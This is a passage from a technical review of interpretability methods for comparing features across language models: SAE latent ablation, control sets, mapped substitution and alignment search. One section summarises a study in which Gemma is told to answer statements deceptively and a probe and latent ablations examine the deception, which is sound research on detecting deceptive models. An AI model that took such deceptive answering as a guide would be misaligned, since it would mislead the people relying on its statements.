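The cross-model accuracy depends heavily on the training objective. Without the reward for reconstructing other models, the variance explained across models fell from 60.2% to 4.2% in the smaller run, while each model's reconstruction of its own activations hardly changed. The result is good evidence that a common code exists for the four models, but weaker evidence that they would arrive at the same latents without being trained to match.

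The researchers also tested the code's effect on behaviour. They encoded one model's activations, decoded them with another model's decoder, and ran the rest of the second model on the result. This recovered 92–96% of the predictive performance lost by replacing the layer's activations with their average, compared with 95–97% for the second model's own code. But the first model's code shifted the second model's predictions about twice as far from the originals as its own code did, measured by KL divergence. The intervention replaces the whole layer, so it could miss a latent that works differently in the two models.

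The researchers did intervene on 280 single latents, adding each latent's direction to each model's activations and recording the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. This probably underestimates how similar the effects are, because the same concept can appear in different words or languages. For example, a latent for geological strata promoted English terms in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. But the researchers chose most of these latents partly because their values correlated well across models, so the figure may not be typical of the dictionary.

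They also steered text generation with 12 latents. At a moderate dose, the intended concept appeared 16 to 22 percentage points more often in every model, while random latents changed the rate by at most 4 points. Some latents, such as one that detects month names, did not have the intended effect at any dose, so a latent can evidently detect a word without causing the model to produce it.

Adding a latent's direction tests whether the latent can push the output a certain way, often at a strength the network would rarely reach by itself. It does not test whether the network relies on the latent's normal value. The paper reports no comparison of what each model loses when a single latent is removed, and no experiment that copies a latent's value from one model into another, so it concludes that its results "do not establish latent-level causal equivalence". The results justify reusing a latent's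 label across the four models after checking it, but they do not justify assuming that the latent has the same causal role in each.

### A rotation between networks trained from different seeds

Networks with the same design and training data still develop different activations if they start from different random weights, which are set by a seed. McCann (2026) studied this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, using nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and even smaller networks trained to match brackets. McCann trained a separate SAE on each copy and compared the decoder directions. At intermediate layers of Pythia, at least 99% of latents had a partner in another copy's SAE with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91–0.93.

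By that measure, the copies had learned nearly the same features. But when McCann applied one copy's SAE to another copy's activations, the explained variance was negative at every layer from the second block on, meaning the SAE did worse than predicting the average. He then fitted a Procrustes rotation between the two copies on a single batch of activations. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

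These findings are hard to reconcile. An SAE's decoder directions lie in the same space as the activations they reconstruct, so a random rotation of the activations should rotate the directions too. Two random directions in Pythia's 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, and even the best match among several thousand would rarely exceed 0.2. McCann's explanation is that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame, but this doesn't account for the match between decoders. The decoders may match because the SAEs all started from the same directions and training changed these little. Until someone explains the match, a high cosine between decoder directions is poor evidence of a shared feature.

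Much of the recovered reconstruction may come from aligning the overall shape of the two activation distributions, which is little evidence that individual latents match. In the bracket-matching networks, random noise with a matching average and covariance scored 0.94 to 0.98 on the same SAEs, while rotated activations scored 0.976 to 0.990. Individual latents agreed only moderately. In Pythia, the average correlation between a latent's values in two copies rose from nearly zero before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it.

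The only test of matching effects used whole components, such as attention heads, in the bracket-matching networks. McCann used the effect of ablating each of ten components in one network to predict the effect of ablating its counterpart in another. Predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.52 to 0.69, although the networks gave almost identical outputs. With only ten components per network, these correlations are imprecise, but they are well below the 0.99 threshold McCann set in advance.

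McCann also recommends rotating steering vectors, the directions researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, before using them in another copy. His blog post *Features of SAEs are universal* predicts that rotation will improve the results, but his reported experiments apply the vectors unrotated. The work comes from one independent researcher and covers only small models, so the rotation result needs replication before anyone relies on it to transfer safety findings.

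### Ablating the latents that a probe reads

Tiwari and colleagues tested directly whether the latents behind an accurate probe affect the model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Their probe, a direction w in the layer 20 activations, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

An SAE allows the probe's score on an activation h to be split into contributions from latents:

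w · h ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + …

Here fᵢ is the value of latent i and dᵢ is its direction. The researchers ranked latents by the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a latent aligns with the probe. They also ranked them by gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each latent would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

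They then ablated three sets of 23 latents and counted how often the answer flipped. Averaged over five runs, ablating shared latents, which ranked high on both lists, flipped 10.5% of answers, compared with 5.9% for latents that ranked high only for the probe and 1.0% for random latents. On held-out statements the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%, so the shared latents had a smaller advantage over the probe-only latents. The paper's headline figure of 27% comes from ablating a larger set of 54 shared latents.

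The shared set had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers chose it partly for its influence on the very output they measured. A further experiment, with 16 latents in every set, helps to judge how much that matters:

| Latents ablated | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
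| Closest to the probe direction | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The gradient ranking alone did no better than the probe ranking, so selection by gradient cannot fully explain the shared set's effect. The most effective latents came from a method that uses no information about the model's answers. It selects latents by their contribution to the probe's score, which depends on how strongly they fire as well as on their alignment. Removing the entire probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found a direction that the model uses here, but the probe's weights alone were not enough to identify the responsible latents.

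It is easy to make the same mistake with a fitted map between networks, because its largest weights show which source latents could change the prediction, and the source network may not rely on those latents. Multiplying each weight by its latent's typical activation would probably give a better shortlist for ablation, though Tiwari and colleagues tested only one model, layer and task. Their results also show that a flip rate can hide the direction of the changes. In one run on 800 statements, ablating 16 shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This made the model more likely to answer "False" without making it more truthful, as accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

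## Ablating the source and the target

A fitted map can be accurate even if the target network doesn't use the feature the map predicts, so testing a claim of correspondence also requires ablating both features. It is best to ablate the target first.

### Why the target comes first

Ablating the target before substituting for it shows whether a substitute has any lost performance to restore. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, and still does when a researcher sets its latent 907 to zero. The researcher then replaces the latent with a value predicted from another model, and accuracy stays at 80%, but a random number might have done equally well. If zeroing the latent had lowered accuracy to 60%, a good substitute would have had 20 points to recover.

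To ablate SAE latents, Tiwari and colleagues subtract their contributions from the activation vector h and run the rest of the model on the result:

h̃ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ

As before, fᵢ and dᵢ are the value and direction of latent i. The sum covers only the latents to be removed. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gets the same vector by zeroing the latents, decoding, and adding back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Without that last step, the experiment would mix the effect of removing the latents with the effect of the SAE's reconstruction errors.

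### Source and target in one network

When the source is upstream of the target, the researcher can measure both its influence on the target and how much of its effect on the output passes through the target. This takes three runs on each input:

1. Run the network normally and record the source *s*, the target *t* and the output *y*.
2. Set *s* to zero and record how *t* and *y* change.
3. Set *s* to zero again, but hold *t* at its value from the first run, and record *y*.

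The third run is the frozen-target test. Suppose t = 2s and y = 3t + s, with *s* = 1 on some input.

| Run | s | t | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Source ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source ablated, target frozen | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Ablating the source lowers the output by 7, but holding the target at its normal value during the ablation reduces the drop to 1. Six sevenths of the source's effect therefore passes through the target. If the output in the last row had been close to 0, the target would respond to the source but transmit little of the source's effect.

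In a nonlinear network, this share can depend on how the researcher measures it. Let t = s, with s = 1, and let the output be the larger of the two. Ablating the source lowers the output from 1 to 0, and freezing the target at 1 restores it, so the whole effect seems to pass through the target. But if the researcher sets only the target to 0, the output stays at 1, and none of the effect seems to pass through the target. Reporting both runs shows that the target is sufficient to maintain the output here but not necessary while the source is intact.

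*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson) describes a related method, edge ablation, as part of its search for circuits. Edge ablation changes the value that one component receives from another and leaves the receiving component's other connections intact. Cutting the edge from source to target tests only their direct link, whereas the frozen-target test covers every route through the target.

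In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so a direction that one layer writes is usually still present in the next. A target latent may therefore fall to zero under source ablation only because it reads the same direction one layer later, which means both latents measure the same quantity. A researcher can check for this by removing the source from the input to the intervening layers but leaving it in the residual stream. If the target still changes, those layers compute at least part of it from the source.

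### Effect profiles for separate networks and contexts

If no computation connects the two features, the researcher ablates each in a separate run and compares the results on matched inputs, such as a sentence and its translation. A feature's effect profile is the list of changes that ablating it causes across all the inputs. Prince and colleagues recorded this kind of profile when they measured accuracy losses for 1,000 image categories, with one entry per category instead of one per input.

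The example below shows why the average effect is not enough. Each number is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer when a researcher ablates a source latent in model A or one of two candidate targets in model B.

| Input | Source | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentence with a negation | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Long sentence with a negation | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Short sentence without one | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
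| Long sentence without one | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.375 |

Candidate 2 has the same average effect as the source, but their profiles correlate at only 0.02 because candidate 2 matters for long sentences. Candidate 1 has a slightly smaller average effect, but its profile correlates with the source's at 0.97. A real comparison needs hundreds of inputs, including many on which the claim predicts no effect.

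Unrelated features will also have similar profiles if the same inputs are difficult for both models, because almost any damage changes a model's answer on inputs it barely gets right. The source's profile therefore has to correlate more strongly with the matched feature's profile than with the profiles of other target features whose ablation is about as disruptive.

This comparison is simplest for SAEs trained on the same network, because every ablation then affects the same outputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) trains SAEs separately on one network, ablates one feature at a time and compares the effects across seeds.

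### What replaces the removed value

A network can't run with a gap in its activations, so every ablation puts some value in place of the one it removes. Li and Janson compare the common choices and propose the last one in this list:

| Ablation | Replacement for the feature's value |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | The average over the task's inputs |
| Resampled | The value on another input, drawn at random |
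| Counterfactual | The value on an altered version of the same input, for example with different names |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the model's predictions least |

They distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information that later layers needed, while spoofing inserts misleading information. If a value from a sentence about Tom replaces the corresponding value in a sentence about Mary, the model loses "Mary" and also gains evidence for "Tom". Only the damage from deletion measures how much the model needed the original value.

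Optimal ablation minimises spoofing by using the constant that does the least damage on average. Any replacement that ignores the input is a constant or a random mixture of constants, and a mixture does at least as much damage on average as the best constant in it. If zero, mean or resampled ablation does more damage than optimal ablation, the extra damage must therefore come from spoofing.

Li and Janson measured these effects in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on indirect object identification. In this task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that Mary gave an apple to someone, and has to answer "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was only 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under resampling and 33% of the loss under mean ablation, so most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero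 ablation was an artefact of the replacement. The ablation method also changed the ranking of components. The rank correlation with the ranking from counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

The components in that experiment were attention heads, which move information between token positions, and the larger blocks that process each position separately. Neither normally outputs exactly zero. An SAE latent is zero on most inputs, so zero is a normal value for it. Suppose a latent fires on 1% of inputs, always at strength 5. Zero ablation changes only that 1%. Mean ablation sets the latent to 0.05 everywhere, which almost removes it where it fires and slightly activates it everywhere else. Resampling occasionally inserts a value of 5 into an unrelated sentence. Zero is usually the most natural choice for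 a single latent, while mean or resampled values are better for heads and dense directions.

Repeating the test with a second method is still worthwhile. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses resampling to check whether zeroing latents had made its rankings unstable. Marginal resampling draws a new value at every token, while support-preserving resampling draws a new non-zero value only where the latent already fires, which tests whether its exact strength matters rather than its presence. In GPT-2, separately trained SAEs shared only 4% of their 50 most influential latents under marginal resampling, so zeroing had not caused the instability. Keeping the activations' dominant direction out of the SAE's input and adding it back afterwards raised the figure to 77.5%.

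When comparing two networks, the researcher should choose the ablation method in advance and use it for both features. If the researcher sets the source feature to zero but replaces the target feature with a random draw, part of any difference between their profiles comes from the method.

### Controls of matched size and firing rate

Larger changes to the activations usually have larger effects, whatever the removed feature represents. An ablation result therefore needs a comparison with ablations of other features that fire about as often and contribute about as much to the activations.

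*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) gives a procedure for building a control set whose contribution matches that of the chosen latents in size. The researcher calculates the length of the vector that the chosen latents jointly add to the residual stream, then puts other latents into the control set in random order until their joint contribution has the same length, within a set tolerance. Matching the number of latents would not be enough, because one strong latent can contribute more than ten weak ones.

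Accounting for the size of the change can even reverse a conclusion. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compares ablating the rarest tenth of an SAE's latents with ablating equally rare latents in an untrained, random dictionary. It measures the effect of each ablation by KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities move. The trained latents had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones, but 1.69 times the effect per unit of change to the activations. Both differences were statistically significant. Dividing by size only partly corrects for it, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. Controls that change the activations by the same amount avoid this problem.

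*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reports a result that holds up against such controls. It identified latents that seemed to support learning from examples in the prompt, and compared them with equally large sets of latents that had similar firing frequency and average strength. Ablating the chosen latents lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. In each combination, the loss was larger than the average loss from 20 control sets.

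Controls can also make a test too easy to pass. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) studies latents that are each tied to a single token and compares each one with five random control latents of similar magnitude. Removing the controls left at least 99.96% of the measured output intact. But that output was the score of the token tied to the studied latent, so a control that strongly affects other tokens would also appear to have no effect. A fairer comparison would measure each control's effect on the output it is most likely to influence.

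Another approach keeps the location and size of the ablation but changes its content. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block in an image model with making changes of the same size at the same position that are unrelated to what the block computed. One version randomly flips the signs of the changes, so the magnitude of the change in each channel matches the real ablation.

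### An ablation that removed the wrong thing

None of these precautions helps if the code ablates the wrong part of the model. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error while auditing an existing program for GPT-2 small. Each attention layer in this model computes a separate vector for each of its 12 heads, joins the vectors end to end, and multiplies the result by a weight matrix that mixes them. To remove one head, the program has to zero that head's segment before this multiplication. The audited program zeroed a segment of the same length afterwards, which removed a slice of all the heads' combined output.

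Huang measured the effect of all 144 heads both ways, on a task where the model continues a repeated sequence of four words. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two methods had none of their five most important heads in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. Because the second method doesn't ablate a head at all, the result shows that a meaningless intervention can produce a plausible ranking of heads, not that two legitimate definitions of ablation disagree. Huang's code therefore tests that the ablation zeroes the requested segment, leaves the other segments unchanged, and has no lasting effect once it is switched off.

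The choice of output measure also affected what the correct method could detect. GPT-2 answered 99.5% of the copying questions correctly, so ablating a head could considerably lower the model's confidence without changing any answers. It answered 0% of the simple addition questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. The log-probability of the correct answer changed in both cases. Effect profiles should use a graded measure such as log-probability wherever possible.

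Huang chose five heads on half of the copying data and tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. It was less clear whether the heads mattered specifically for copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139 in the first run (p = 0.078) and 0.056 in a larger run (p = 0.274). Addition is also a weak comparison task because the model couldn't do it even with the heads intact. A task that the model performs well without these heads would test their specificity better.

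### Recurring, well-aligned and stable features that failed

Three studies ablated features that had already passed another test of correspondence. In the first, *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied features that recurred across languages within one network. They looked for SAE latents that start translation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, two small language models from Google. They used four settings that varied the source language, the target language and the language of the instruction. To qualify, a latent had to fire often and strongly at set points in the prompt, and removing it had to shift the model's activations in a consistent direction. In each model, 22 latents qualified in all four settings.

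The researchers then doubled each latent or set it to zero at the last token of the prompt and scored 862 new translations per setting with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. The table gives the range of changes across the four settings for six of the latents.

| Model and latent | Doubled | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10, 5717 | +2.33 to +5.22 | −5.85 to −0.49 |
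| Gemma 2, layer 12, 2620 | −1.75 to +0.10 | +0.04 to +1.35 |
| Gemma 2, layer 25, 348 | −19.72 to −1.96 | −12.07 to +2.96 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20, 2456 | +0.59 to +2.23 | −4.15 to −3.29 |
| Gemma 3, layer 18, 11066 | +0.58 to +0.95 | −1.95 to −0.46 |
| Gemma 3, layer 12, 273 | −6.41 to −1.39 | −19.72 to −10.49 |

Only one latent per model, 5717 in Gemma 2 and 2456 in Gemma 3, had a large and consistent effect in both directions. In a wider test of 23 settings, doubling 5717 improved translation in every setting, by 1.00 to 7.46 points, and removing it made translation worse in every setting. Latent 2456 behaved similarly except in translation from Arabic to English with an Arabic instruction. These results strongly support the claim that each of these two latents has the same role across languages.

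The other 21 latents in each model are a more mixed group than Nguyen and colleagues suggest. In Gemma 3, six of them also improved translation when doubled and worsened it when removed in all four settings, though by smaller amounts. In Gemma 2, none did so in every setting. Removing Gemma 3's latent 273 harmed translation more than removing any other latent, but doubling it also did harm. Translation seems to require this latent at roughly its normal value, which doesn't fit a switch that starts translation. Since the experiment measured only translation, removing the latent may damage other abilities just as badly.

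The second study tested features whose directions matched. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a toy network with known true features, trained SAEs on it, and paired each of 22 true features with the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity to it. In a deliberately degraded SAE, ablating the matched latent had no effect for 17 of the 22 pairs, because the latent never fired when the feature was present. One of those 17 pairs had a cosine of 0.92, above the usual matching threshold of 0.90.

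Bal's abstract describes these 17 as 77% of the features that passed the threshold. That can't be right, because only about two of the 22 pairs in this SAE passed it. The rate also changed when Bal retrained the same design with a fully repeatable procedure. In that run, 18 pairs passed and 3 of them had no effect.

The more telling failures came from a well-trained SAE, where 2 of the 22 matches had no effect despite cosines above 0.999. The toy network had stored some features in pairs that share a direction but have opposite signs. For each such direction, the SAE learned one latent, which fires only on the positive side. Because the matching ignored signs, it matched both features in a pair to the same latent, which never fired for one of them. Matching by signed cosine would have excluded these two cases. Bal also used 83 concepts to audit a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Seven concepts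 had a match above the threshold, and one of the matched latents never fired for its concept.

In the third study, *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared the language model Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics. They used crosscoders, which are SAEs trained jointly on the activations of two models, to find features specific to one model. These features reappeared when the researchers retrained the crosscoder from other seeds. But in 100 paired comparisons, ablating them did not have a detectably more specific effect on the task than ablating random features of matched magnitude.

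In a further control, both sides of the crosscoder received identical activations from the base model, and no such features appeared. When the two sides instead received different halves of the data, 50 to 200 times as many appeared as in the comparison with the fine-tuned model, and they were similarly stable. These controls suggest that a feature can be reproducible because it reflects a reproducible difference in the data. With only 100 comparisons, the experiment could have missed small effects, so it is evidence against a strong role in the task but does not rule out a weaker one.

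### Grammar features shared across languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of two language models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each combination of language and grammatical concept, such as plural number or past tense, they also trained a probe to detect the concept from that layer's activations. The data covered 23 languages.

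The researchers estimated each latent's influence on each probe and listed the 32 most influential latents for each probe. A latent counted as multilingual if it appeared on the lists of at least two languages for the same concept. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Ablating all the multilingual latents in Llama lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%. The probes depended much less on latents that appeared for only one language.

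The ablation therefore impaired the probes' performance across languages, not the model's. The SAE and the probes read the same layer, so the test involves none of the model's later computation. The latents had also been selected for their influence on these probes. The result is good evidence that one set of latents carries grammatical information in many languages, but it doesn't show that the model uses those latents to produce grammatical text.

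In a separate experiment on the model's output, Brinkmann and colleagues chose one latent per concept by hand and set it to a multiple of its highest recorded value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the targeted concept in the translation, for example from present to past tense, and rarely affected other grammatical concepts. For some concepts one latent was not enough, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense. Some latents that strongly affected a probe did not similarly affect the generated text. Together, the experiments show that certain shared latents can change grammar in several languages. To test whether the model normally relies on these latents, one would ablate them at their ordinary values and compare the effect profiles of its output in each language.

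### When ablation misses a feature that matters

Ablation can also miss a feature that contributes to the output but has a backup, as in the earlier example of a model that refuses a request if either of two features is active.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) argues that such partial effects are typical of real language models. Munigety trained an SAE on GPT-2 small for the task with Mary and John, and found latents that fire when a particular name is the correct answer. Ablating one of them lowered the model's preference for the correct name by an average of 0.67 logits (units of the model's raw output scores) on prompts where that name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Yet when Munigety ablated fifteen such latents together, the model still answered 98.4% of the prompts correctly.

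He takes this as evidence of redundant pathways, but the result has simpler explanations. The ten latents he describes in detail each respond to a different name, so the fifteen ablations probably removed only one or two latents relevant to any given prompt. The correct name also started with a lead of about 3.7 logits, so a loss of 0.67 will seldom change the answer. Redundancy may well exist, since the fifteen latents account for only 31% of the variance in the activations. One could test for it by ablating all the latents that respond to the same name and measuring the change in logits.

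When Munigety rephrased the sentences, the same latents still fired strongly, but their average ablation effect fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. Two features could therefore have similar profiles on one sentence pattern and different ones on another, which is a reason to vary the wording when measuring them.

A second source of false negatives is self-repair, in which later components seem to make up for the one that a researcher has removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later components do not react to the damage at all. In their account, some components constantly work against a signal from earlier in the network, in proportion to its strength. They express the effect of such a component r as a straight line:

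E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, "own" is the part of the effect that doesn't depend on λ, and γ is fixed before any ablation. Suppose a source feature adds 3 to the score of the correct answer, and a later head with γ = −1/3 subtracts 1 in response. Ablating the source removes both contributions, so the score falls by 2 and the head seems to have repaired a third of the damage. If the researcher holds the head's output at its normal value, the score falls by the full 3.

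Seven of the ten testable heads in GPT-2's circuit for this task followed the line, and all seven opposed the signal. The other three did not fit, so this explanation probably doesn't cover every case of self-repair. Under either explanation, the change in the output is smaller than the source's direct contribution. Two networks that use a feature in the same way could also show different effects if only one of them has a component that opposes the signal.

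Ablating features in groups helps uncover redundancy. The researcher ablates two features separately and then together, and compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. In the refusal example, the separate effects are zero but the joint ablation stops the refusal, so the features are backups for each other. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* uses group and pairwise ablation on an image model and finds that the amount of compensation depends on what the removed block computes, not just on the size of the change. Group ablations need their own controls, since removing more features does more damage whether or not they are redundant. If only one of two networks has a backup for the feature, a fair comparison ablates both the feature and its backup in that network.

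The other remedy is to steer the feature in both directions. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, did this for latents in Gemma 3 that distinguish the model's default assistant from characters it plays. They added each latent's direction to the activations at plus or minus twice its highest recorded value, generated 72 texts per latent from 12 prompts, and asked another language model to describe any consistent change. They divided the texts into six groups of 12 by prompt type and steering direction, and kept a latent only if at least 10 texts in each of at least two groups showed the change.

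Steering can reveal an influence that a backup would hide under ablation but, as in the *SharedSAE* experiments, it doesn't show that a network relies on the feature's normal value. Danilov and colleagues applied the change to every token, including those where the latent would have been inactive, and the negative dose pushes the activations well past where ablation would leave them. Some latents in Bal's toy network never fired for their matched feature but could still steer it strongly when he gave them negative values, which the SAE itself never produces.

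## Substituting the mapped source for the target

Ablation shows whether the target feature affects its own network's behavior. Mapped substitution replaces that feature with a value computed from the source and tests whether the value has the same effects.

Suppose a researcher has found a subspace in model A that tracks which day of the week a text names, and claims that it corresponds to a subspace in model B. The base input, which model B will process, is "The museum closes on Monday", followed by a question about which day the museum closes. The donor input is the same text with "Thursday". The test has five steps:

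1. Run model B on the base input and confirm that it answers "Monday".
2. Run model A on the donor input and record the source's value at the last token.
3. Apply the fitted map to get a predicted value for the target.
4. Run model B on the base input again. At the last token, overwrite the target's value with the predicted one, leave the rest of the activation vector as it is, and let the later layers continue.
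5. Compare the answer with a prediction written down before the run, in this case "Thursday".

Model B never receives the word "Thursday" as text, so if it reliably gives that answer, the information must have come through the mapped value.

The researcher has to fit the map on other inputs and freeze it before the test. The prediction should also come from outside the two networks. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), the task is to decide how the meaning of one sentence relates to that of another, and the prediction comes from a small symbolic model of that task. The researchers set one variable in the symbolic model to its value on a second example and work out the new answer. They then make the matching swap inside a single neural network and check whether it gives the same answer. Mapped substitution extends this swap, which they call an interchange intervention, to two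 networks.

### Why donor and base must differ

If the donor also named Monday, model B's answer should stay the same. A target subspace with no effect on the answer would pass that test, and so would a map that always predicted the same value, if that value left the answer unchanged. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* therefore focuses on pairs where the swap should change the output.

It helps if the donor differs in other ways too. If the donor is "The library opens on Thursday", model B's output should now be that the museum closes on Thursday, but its answer to which building the text is about should still be the museum. If that answer changes to "library", the subspace holds more than the day.

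### Layers, subspaces and single features

Let h_A be model A's activation vector on the donor, h_B model B's on the base, and M the map. The researcher can replace three different amounts of h_B:

| What the researcher replaces | New value of h_B |
|---|---|
| Whole layer | M(h_A) |
| Subspace | h_B + P(M(h_A) − h_B) |
| Single latent | h_B + (t̂ − t)d |

P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the target subspace. In the last row, t is the latent's own value, t̂ is the mapped value, and d is the latent's direction.

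Researchers call the whole-layer version model stitching, because it joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Both parts usually process the same text, so the donor and base inputs are identical. This is acceptable because the map must supply everything model B's later layers use, and performance collapses if it doesn't. In a transformer, this holds only if the researcher replaces the layer at every token, since later layers can otherwise get the information from unreplaced tokens. A good result supports a claim about the layer as a whole but, like a high CKA, doesn't show which features match.

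Using single SAE latents also restricts the choice of pairs, because the map is tested only when the latent is active on the donor. A latent is usually zero, and if it is active on the base but not on the donor, substituting the donor's value is the same as ablating it.

### Reference runs and the score

A result such as "model B answered 'Thursday' with a probability of 61%" means little by itself. Three further runs on the same base input give it a scale. In the example, they might look like this:

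| Value written over model B's target | Role | Probability of "Thursday" |
|---|---|---|
| Model B's own value on the donor | Ceiling | 82% |
| Mapped from model A on the donor | Test | 61% |
| Average value (ablation) | Floor | 12% |
| Mapped from model A on an unrelated donor that names Saturday | Control | 5% |

The score is the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the mapped value recovers:

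score = (mapped − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (61 − 12) / (82 − 12) = 0.70

The control scores −0.10. The score is negative because the unrelated donor pushes model B towards "Saturday", as it should if the mapped value carries a particular day. If the control had also scored 0.70, the effect could not depend on the donor's content.

The ceiling helps distinguish a bad map from a bad place to intervene. If model B's own donor value doesn't change the answer either, the ceiling is close to the floor and the experiment can't test the map. Averaging each run over many pairs before dividing is safer than averaging the scores of single pairs, because some pairs will have almost no gap between ceiling and floor. The recovery figures from the *SharedSAE* experiment that ran one model on another's code were whole-layer scores of this kind.

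### Model Alignment Search

The tests above need a target subspace to start with. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns one. DAS uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the network's activations that puts a chosen variable in the first few coordinates, so that swapping those coordinates between inputs has the predicted effect. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps that have this effect. On one task, DAS found a subspace for whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "mammal") with an IIA of 100%.

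DAS compares a network with a symbolic algorithm. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, replaces the algorithm with a second network. Model Alignment Search (MAS) learns a rotation for each network, Q_A and Q_B, each of which may also rescale the activations by a constant. The swap from A into B is

new h_B = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A]

The matrix D keeps the first few rotated coordinates and sets the rest to zero, while I − D does the opposite. If the rotated base vector is (2, 7, −1), the rotated donor vector is (5, 0, 4) and the shared subspace has one dimension, the result is (5, 7, −1). Undoing B's rotation turns this into an ordinary activation vector for B's later layers.

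MAS trains both rotations on four kinds of swap: from A into B, from B into A, and between two inputs within each network. The within-network swaps help restrict the shared coordinates to information that affects the network's own behaviour. Grant then tests held-out swaps and reports the IIA of the worst direction, so a map that works only one way gets a low score.

The main experiments use small networks trained on counting. In the basic task, a network receives up to 20 items and a signal, then must produce one response token per item and stop. If the base run has two responses left and the donor run has four, a successful swap makes the network produce four more before stopping. A trial counts as correct only if every predictable token is right.

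Gated recurrent units (GRUs), which pass one hidden state from token to token, aligned well with GRUs trained from other seeds. Between GRUs and transformers, MAS transfer was low for hidden states even though CKA and RSA were fairly high. Grant explains that these transformers recount the earlier tokens at every step instead of storing a running count. Presumably even a transformer's own donor state would fail to change its behaviour, which would put a low ceiling on transfer from a GRU. The low score therefore doesn't show that the two architectures represent numbers differently. The result is still a good example of a functional difference that CKA doesn't detect, since overwriting one state controls the GRU but not the transformer.

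Grant trained other GRUs to respond with the count modulo 4 or rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS found a swappable number variable within each kind of network, which provides a proper ceiling for comparing tasks. Swaps between networks trained on different tasks succeeded less often, so the networks seem to represent numbers differently. In another task, with written sums, the count from the basic task aligned well with the number of operations remaining, but less well with the running total. Restricting the total to the same range of values, 1 to 10, removed only part of the difference.

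Grant also applied the method to copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, each fine-tuned on either toxic or non-toxic text. Copies fine-tuned on toxic text aligned better with each other than with the non-toxic copies, but the non-toxic copies aligned no better with each other than with the toxic ones. Testing an unknown model for toxicity this way would therefore require a toxic model for comparison.

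In another variant, the researcher can record from one of the two systems but can't intervene on it, as with most brain recordings. Training on behaviour alone then gives a poor map into that system. Grant improves the map by also rewarding swapped states that resemble recorded states with the predicted values. He tested this on two artificial networks, treating one as inaccessible during training, so he could check the result by intervening on both. Confirming the match in a real brain would still require stimulation.

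### What a stitching map can use

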